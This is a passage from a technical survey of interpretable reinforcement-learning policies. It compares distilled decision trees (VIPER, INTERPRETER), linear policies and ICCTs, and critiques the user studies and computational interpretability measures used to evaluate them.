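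A program that fits a tree to these records chooses the first tree, which gets no reward from this start. The second tree is optimal, but the program doesn't choose it because it copies the neural policy very poorly.

More data from the tree's own play would help, since the first tree would keep visiting the top right cell and collect corrections there. VIPER's weights should help even more. With exact action values, the goal has a weight of zero, because no action there is better than any other, and VIPER would choose an optimal tree. But teachers learn only estimates of these values, and small errors can give the goal some weight.

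Kohler and colleagues tested both methods on teachers trained with Q-learning. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found an optimal one-test tree. When the teacher always took the first of the tied actions in a fixed order, it usually moved left in the goal, and the two methods found an optimal tree less often. Two teachers with equal rewards can therefore produce trees of very different quality, and the designer can't predict this difference from the rewards.

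The conflict also arises without ties, because a teacher may follow a complicated strategy that a small tree cannot reproduce when a simpler one would suit the tree better. In Topin and colleagues' driving task, VIPER's tree hit potholes because it copied lane changes imperfectly, when it could have stayed in the slow lane. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* argues more generally that copies perform poorly when the tree approximates the expert poorly. One response, MOET, uses a mixture of trees for different parts of the state space, but this gives people more to read.

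INTERPRETER chooses among finished trees by reward, and DACP includes a reward check. Both steps reduce the problem but don't remove it, because both methods start from trees that a program grew to agree with the teacher. Even so, a program may produce a better tree with a slightly wrong objective that it can optimise well than with the right one that it can't, as VIPER's better score than DTPO's on Pendulum suggests.

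### What the copy reveals about its teacher

When people read a copied tree to find out how the network works, any disagreement between the two could mislead them, even if it doesn't lower the reward. Pruning makes this worse, because DACP checks the tree's reward but not whether the tree still makes the same decisions as the network.

A copy can still provide useful leads. INTERPRETER's developers looked at which inputs mattered most in their 16-node trees for Seaquest and for Kangaroo, where the player is meant to climb up and save a young kangaroo. The goal was not among the most important inputs in either game. This suggested that the networks were not pursuing those goals, and the researchers confirmed it by watching them play. Instead, the networks fought sharks and monkeys, which earns points.

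Without such a check, a reader can blame the network for a fault in the copy. The VIPER tree for the simplified Pong could miss the ball in a situation its teacher handled correctly. Similarly, INTERPRETER's Pong program has a condition on the opponent's height, but the opponent and the ball are almost always at the same height, so CART could have chosen that condition even if the network relied on the ball. To find out what the network uses, someone has to run the network itself against the motionless opponent.

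Even perfect agreement does not show that the tree and the teacher make decisions in the same way, as Rudin's COMPAS example suggests. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues applied INTERPRETER to a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting tree matched the expert's decisions 100% of the time, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen, and another subtracts the plants' biomass from that amount. The expert's rule was simpler than the tree, and someone who had only the tree would struggle to recover the three dates.

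## Tree, linear and neural policies compared

A designer who wants a readable policy can also use a linear one, which is enough for some tasks. Kohler and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mania, Guy and Recht showing that linear policies can solve standard tasks with simulated robots. The actions in these tasks are continuous torques, one for each joint, and at each step a linear policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the robot's measurements.

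Mania, Guy and Recht used random search, which needs neither a teacher nor the gradient of the policy. In a basic version, a program makes a small random change to all the weights and runs the robot, then makes the opposite change to the original weights and runs it again. If the first run earns a reward of 105 and the second 95, the program moves the original weights slightly in the first direction and repeats with a new random change. Random search suits linear policies better than trees, because almost any change in a weight changes the torques a little, and usually the reward too, while most small changes to a tree's threshold leave every decision the same, as in the four-cell grid world.

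### How much there is to read

HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, has 17 measurements and six torques, so a linear policy for it has 17 × 6 = 102 weights, plus six constants if the designer includes them. An older version of Humanoid, a simulated person, has 376 measurements and 17 torques, so its linear policy has 6,392 weights. Nobody could keep the Humanoid policy in mind all at once, and even the HalfCheetah policy has about five times as many parameters as the 20 that Lipton thought most people could handle.

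A reader could still study the HalfCheetah policy one joint at a time, since each torque depends on only 17 weights and a constant. In one respect these weights are easier to interpret than those in the MountainCar policy, where only the differences between scores matter. Each sum in the HalfCheetah policy is itself a torque, so each weight has its own effect. But the measurements rarely change separately, because a running robot's joints swing in a regular pattern. Changing one angle while holding the others fixed may produce a posture that the robot never takes.

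Continuous actions also make trees longer, because each leaf needs one number per joint. For HalfCheetah, a tree with L leaves has 2(L − 1) + 6L = 8L − 2 items, so it is shorter than the linear policy's 108 only with 13 leaves or fewer. For the older Humanoid, a tree can have up to 337 leaves and still be shorter than the linear policy, because a tree's size doesn't depend on the number of measurements. Following a single decision is still much quicker with a tree, because it takes only the comparisons along one path, while the linear policy for HalfCheetah takes 102 multiplications.

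Evidence on whether tree or linear policies earn more reward is thin. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, copied neural policies for two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, into decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions. The trees generally earned the most and the linear regressions the least. But their linear regression predicts the action's number, so in MsPacman, which has nine actions, a result of 6.37 means action 6. The numbers are only labels, yet a state that calls for something between action 2 and action 8 gets action 5, which may be unrelated to either. This model is therefore a poor representative of linear policies.

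Logistic regression, which computes a separate score for each action, is a fairer comparison. The tree usually performed better, but logistic regression outperformed it when both copied one of the three MsPacman teachers. Logistic regression may have had too little training data. Qian and Zhao fitted each model to one state for every pair of actions, which gave 36 states in MsPacman. With 16 inputs, each score has 17 parameters, so even four actions need 68, too many to estimate reliably from 36 examples.

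### Linear models in the leaves

The ICCTs of Paleja and colleagues can combine the two forms, with a tree that identifies the situation and a small linear model in each leaf that sets the action. The designer decides in advance how many inputs each linear model may use. During training, every leaf keeps a selection weight for each input, and its linear model uses only the inputs with the largest selection weights. Paleja and colleagues also tried penalizing the size of the coefficients, but this left many of them close to zero rather than exactly zero, so a reader would still have had to read them.

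*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a longer account of ICCTs, prints a tree for LunarLander in which each linear model uses one input. One leaf applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero. In that leaf, the policy computes

main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2

side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5.

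At an angle of 0.1 radians, the outputs are 0.41 and 0.48. The side thrust changes direction at about 0.05 radians and grows as the lander tilts further. A tree with fixed outputs would need many leaves to approximate these two lines.

The table compares ICCTs that use two inputs per linear model, ordinary trees trained with DAgger to copy a network, and networks of different sizes. It gives the average reward over five runs, followed by the number of parameters.

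| Task | Copied tree | ICCT, two inputs | Small MLP | Best larger MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 184.7 (126) | 258.4 (101) | 231.6 (110) | 298.5 (68,610) |
| Lane keeping | 395.2 (46) | 458.5 (125) | 474.7 (127) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,249.4 (122) | 1,280.4 (205) | 646.4 (221) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
| Figure-8 | 1,113.8 (46) | 1,088.6 (125) | 868.4 (103) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

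With similar numbers of parameters, the ICCT did much better than the small network on the multi-lane ring and figure-8, and slightly worse on lane keeping. On LunarLander, the small network's results varied so much between runs that its difference from the ICCT may be due to chance. The ICCT does much less arithmetic per decision on that task, despite the similar number of parameters. It has eight leaves, so each decision takes three comparisons and four multiplications. The small network's 110 parameters are consistent with two hidden layers of six units, which take 96 multiplications.

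Paleja and colleagues write that on the multi-lane ring their trees outperform networks by 33% on average with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% is relative to the average of three networks, including the small one that scored 646.4, while the reduction in parameters is relative to the largest. Compared with the best network, the ICCT in the table earned about 3% more with 16 times fewer parameters, which is still a good result for a policy that people can read.

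The comparison does not include a plain linear policy, which is an ICCT with a single leaf. When the researchers varied the number of leaves on LunarLander, they started at two, and adding more raised the reward only slightly. A single leaf might therefore have done nearly as well, which would mean that most of the performance comes from the linear models and very little from the tree.

Linear leaves do not make a tree much harder to verify. Each leaf covers a box, and a computer can find the highest output in a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range raises the sum. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. The formula for robustness in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* contains a mistake. For each leaf with a different output, it uses the smallest change needed on any one feature, but all the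 features have to end up inside the leaf's box. For the clinic's patient, it gives a robustness of 0 instead of 0.5. The formula should take the largest change for each leaf, then the smallest of these across leaves.

### People working with policies

Researchers have also run small experiments in which people use or judge policies. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a tree, a rule list and a simplified network for CartPole. With each policy, participants predicted the action in five states and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and took significantly less time with them. The main results don't include how many predictions were right, so they don't show that participants understood the tree or the list better.

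The network was also an odd choice for the comparison. To make the arithmetic easier, Silva and colleagues simplified its weights and removed the nonlinear functions between its layers, which left a linear model split into more steps than it needs. For example, if h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₂ + x₃ and the output is h₁ − h₂, the output is x₁ − x₃. CartPole has four inputs and two actions, so a linear policy needs only one sum of four terms and a constant, which participants could compare with zero. They might have found that much easier than the simplified network. After the experiment, participants who saw the full network said they would have given up if they had been asked to use it.

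*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* reports an experiment in which 34 people worked out the outputs of policies for driving a simulated car. They used a tree (an ICCT), a written description of an ICCT's rules, and a neural network (an MLP), three times each, and gave an acceleration and a lane change each time. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were faster with both the tree and the written description than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The evidence was stronger for time and ratings (p < 0.001) than for accuracy (p < 0.05).

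The tree diagram and the written description did not differ significantly on any measure. This does not contradict Huysmans and colleagues, whose students did better with tables than with trees, because neither version was a table and 34 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Participants did not improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate the first time, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first questions involved fewer cars. Some participants also saw a picture of the traffic, but this did not improve their accuracy, presumably because they only had to carry out a calculation that did not require it. The picture might have helped them judge whether the car's action was sensible.

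*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports a survey, which measured only opinion, in which nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated four Pong policies from 0 to 10 on how explainable, interpretable, trustworthy and easy to correct they were. INTERPRETER's Python program came first, ahead of NUDGE, which expresses policies in first-order logic. The other two were a long set of rules about distances and trajectories, and a set of polynomials over the last four game states. None was a plain linear policy or a neural network, so the survey cannot support the usual ranking. If anything, it conflicts with placing ordinary trees above oblique ones, because the winning program compares pairs of coordinates, which makes it an oblique tree.

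This survey didn't ask participants to predict an action. The instructions told them to understand the principle of each policy and said they didn't have to read it carefully. A short program looks better at a glance than a page of polynomials, but the ratings don't show whether a reader would find a fault like the test on the opponent's height in INTERPRETER's Pong program. Participants also had to give their names, which may have made them more generous to the researchers who had contacted them.

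Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to trace a decision tree for MsPacman in four trials, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. The experiment used only one model, so it cannot show whether a tree is easier to follow than other models. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and one test checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A person can apply this test without knowing what feature 12 represents, so the tree is simulatable but not decomposable. The neural network still does most of the processing that turns the screen into an action.

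The tracing tasks in these experiments all concern single decisions. None required participants to predict where a policy would take the agent after 20 steps or whether the pole would fall. Experimenters could easily test such predictions, because they can get the right answers by running the policy.

### Measuring policies without people

Experiments with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues compared policies by computer. They copied trained networks into 15 kinds of smaller policy: one linear kind, five sizes each of ordinary and oblique tree, and four sizes of MLP. Repeating this across 16 tasks gave them about 40,000 policies. About 35,000 of these were for simple control tasks such as CartPole, about 5,000 for simulated robots and about 400 for Atari games. Their conclusions about easy tasks therefore rest on far more data than those about hard ones.

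Kohler and colleagues' two measures, the time a policy takes to choose an action and its size in bytes, are misleading if they depend on the software. A library can compute a whole layer of weighted sums with one fast array operation, whereas a person has to do the multiplications one at a time. Calling the library also takes time, which can hide differences between small models. Kohler and colleagues found that policies of the same class, in their original form, had almost the same measurements even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

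They therefore rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that carries out one operation after another, a step they call unfolding. The linear policy for MountainCar becomes three sums and a few comparisons, and a tree becomes nested if-else statements.

A tree's speed can depend heavily on the software that runs it. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, INTERPRETER's trees with 64 tests took an average of 236 microseconds per decision in the library scikit-learn. As plain Python programs, they took 7.9 microseconds, averaged over the 12 tasks in the paper's table. The paper's text gives this second figure as 79 microseconds, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point. The thirtyfold difference between scikit-learn and plain Python has nothing to do with how easy the trees are for a person to follow.

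After unfolding, trees were faster than MLPs, but an MLP could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither class was more interpretable on both measures. The counts of operations and items for LunarLander showed a similar split.

### Seconds, bytes and human effort

Unfolding removes the differences between libraries, but the measures still depend on what is hard for a computer. A processor can multiply a velocity by −30.830 about as quickly as compare two numbers. Slack and colleagues' experiment suggests that people find multiplication much harder. The time measure therefore probably understates how much easier it is for a person to follow a tree.

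The size measure may also be unfair to trees because of indentation. Python programs use indentation to show which statements belong together, and the standard style that Kohler and colleagues used adds four spaces per level. With short variable names, a complete tree of depth 6 takes about 5,750 bytes as program text, of which 3,600 are spaces. If the measured size includes these spaces, it counts them as more to read, although they make the program easier to read.

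Neither measure depends on what the inputs mean. The unfolded MountainCar policy refers to position and velocity as s[0] and s[1], and it would take the same time and space if these were two anonymous sensor readings. Kohler and colleagues claim to measure only simulatability, so this is a limit of their method and not an error. They also did not study sparse linear policies and networks, in which many weights are zero, and they acknowledge that sparsity could change the timings substantially.

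A more serious problem is how Kohler and colleagues validated the measures. They checked that their results agreed with Lipton and with the works they cite as user studies, but did not give any of their policies to people. The works cited as user studies probably contain no suitable experiment. The check was also hard to fail. Kohler and colleagues count the faster trees as agreement with the user studies and the smaller MLPs as agreement with Lipton's remark about compact networks. If trees had been better on both measures, that would have agreed with the supposed user studies too.

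A proper validation would give people a sample of the policies and test whether time and size predict the errors people make. Slack and colleagues did something similar with operation counts and got a mixed result. Kohler and colleagues proposed a method for doing without people, so the 2025 measures have no basis in human experiments. Qian and Zhao could give the opposite impression when they write that their tracing task follows a protocol Kohler and colleagues proposed.

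### Verification times and language models

Kohler and colleagues also compared their measures with the time it takes to verify a policy. For each task they generated 500 random queries, each giving a range of states and a range of actions. A program then searched for a state in the first range where the policy chooses an action in the second. If those actions are dangerous, a designer wants no such state to exist, so the researchers kept only the queries where the program proved that none does.

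They plotted the verification times for MLPs and concluded that verification time falls exponentially as a network becomes more interpretable by either measure. The evidence for an exponential trend is weak, because they tested only four sizes of network, the largest with two layers of 16 units, and other curves could fit the same points. Random queries may also be easier or harder than the ones an engineer would choose. The result makes it plausible that smaller and faster networks take less time to verify, but it doesn't measure whether people understand them better.

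A language model could also replace human readers. In a 2024 proposal by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, a language model tries to explain a policy written as a program, and researchers derive a score from the result. Kohler and colleagues reject this method as too inefficient for large experiments. The inefficiency would matter if they had to score all 40,000 policies, but they base their final comparison on the best policy of each kind in each task, which is at most 15 × 16 = 240 policies.

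The INTERPRETER paper raises the better objection that a language model may have learned how to play Pong from its training data and describe a sensible strategy even if the program does something else. Renaming the variables would make this harder, but would also remove the information that human readers use to judge whether a rule makes sense. Scores from a language model need to be validated against people just as much as measurements in seconds do.

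### Whether readable policies earn less

Some researchers deny that a policy must trade reward for interpretability. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin showed in 2022, according to Kohler and colleagues, that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Kohler and colleagues reply that a tree policy is not necessarily interpretable. The result about mazes also may not apply to robots or games.

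Kohler and colleagues ran the best policy of each kind for 100 new episodes, so that one lucky evaluation could not decide the result. By every measure they used, an MLP offered the best trade-off on LunarLander and a tree did on Pong. They do not explain why, but LunarLander has only eight inputs, so a small network needs few multiplications, and good landings may depend on combinations of inputs, such as height and speed, which an ordinary tree can only approximate in steps.

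The Pong result is surprising because ordinary trees of up to 64 nodes never scored close to their teachers on Atari games in the INTERPRETER experiments. However, Kohler and colleagues counted Pong as solved at a score of 14, well below the maximum of 21, and allowed larger trees.

They also write that Pong requires a minimum level of interpretability, because only policies above that level solved the game. This cannot be true of policies in general, because their trained network also solved Pong and was far larger than any of its copies. The network solved it by definition, since they set the threshold for solving each Atari game at the network's score or a human player's, whichever was lower. Their explanation is that simpler policies generalise better, but the larger copies may also have been harder to fit with the default training settings.

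No copy solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretable policies are hard to find when a task has many inputs. They also trained a random forest to predict a policy's measurements from features of the task. The number of inputs was the most important predictor, with an importance of about 81% for time and 36% for size. But they had only 16 tasks, and for linear policies and networks the relationship follows from arithmetic, because every extra input adds multiplications. The failure on Seaquest is better evidence, though it comes from one game and one way of fitting the policies.

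A small copy can also earn little reward because of how it was copied rather than because it is too simple for the task, as in the four-cell grid world. In Qian and Zhao's experiments, one logistic regression matched its MsPacman teacher's action in 82.9% of states but performed poorly, while a RoadRunner tree matched its teacher's action in only 54.7% of states and slightly outperformed it.

For Paleja and colleagues' trees, which learned from reward, the trade-off differs between tasks. On LunarLander, where a reward above 200 counts as a successful landing, an eight-leaf ICCT earned more reward when each of its linear models had more inputs.

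| Inputs per linear model | Parameters | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 190.1 |
| 2 | 101 | 258.4 |
| 3 | 133 | 275.8 |
| 8 | 165 | 300.5 |

A designer who only needs a successful landing could stop at two inputs. Figure-8 had no such trade-off. ICCTs with all the inputs scored 994.1, less than ICCTs with two, and the ordinary 16-leaf trees scored slightly higher than even the largest network. The 16-leaf trees had learned by copying that network, so neither their simple form nor the copying reduced the reward on this task.

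Policies that earn similar rewards can differ in safety, which matters more to a passenger. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* compares eight policies on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. Their rewards were all between 859 and 911, although the smallest policy had 15 parameters and the largest had 71,426. But the number of unsafe lane changes over ten episodes ranged from 0 to 30. A four-leaf ICCT with two inputs per linear model made none, and neither did a neural network with 862 parameters. Another four-leaf ICCT made 30, although it was one of the easiest policies to read, with one input per linear model and only 33 parameters.
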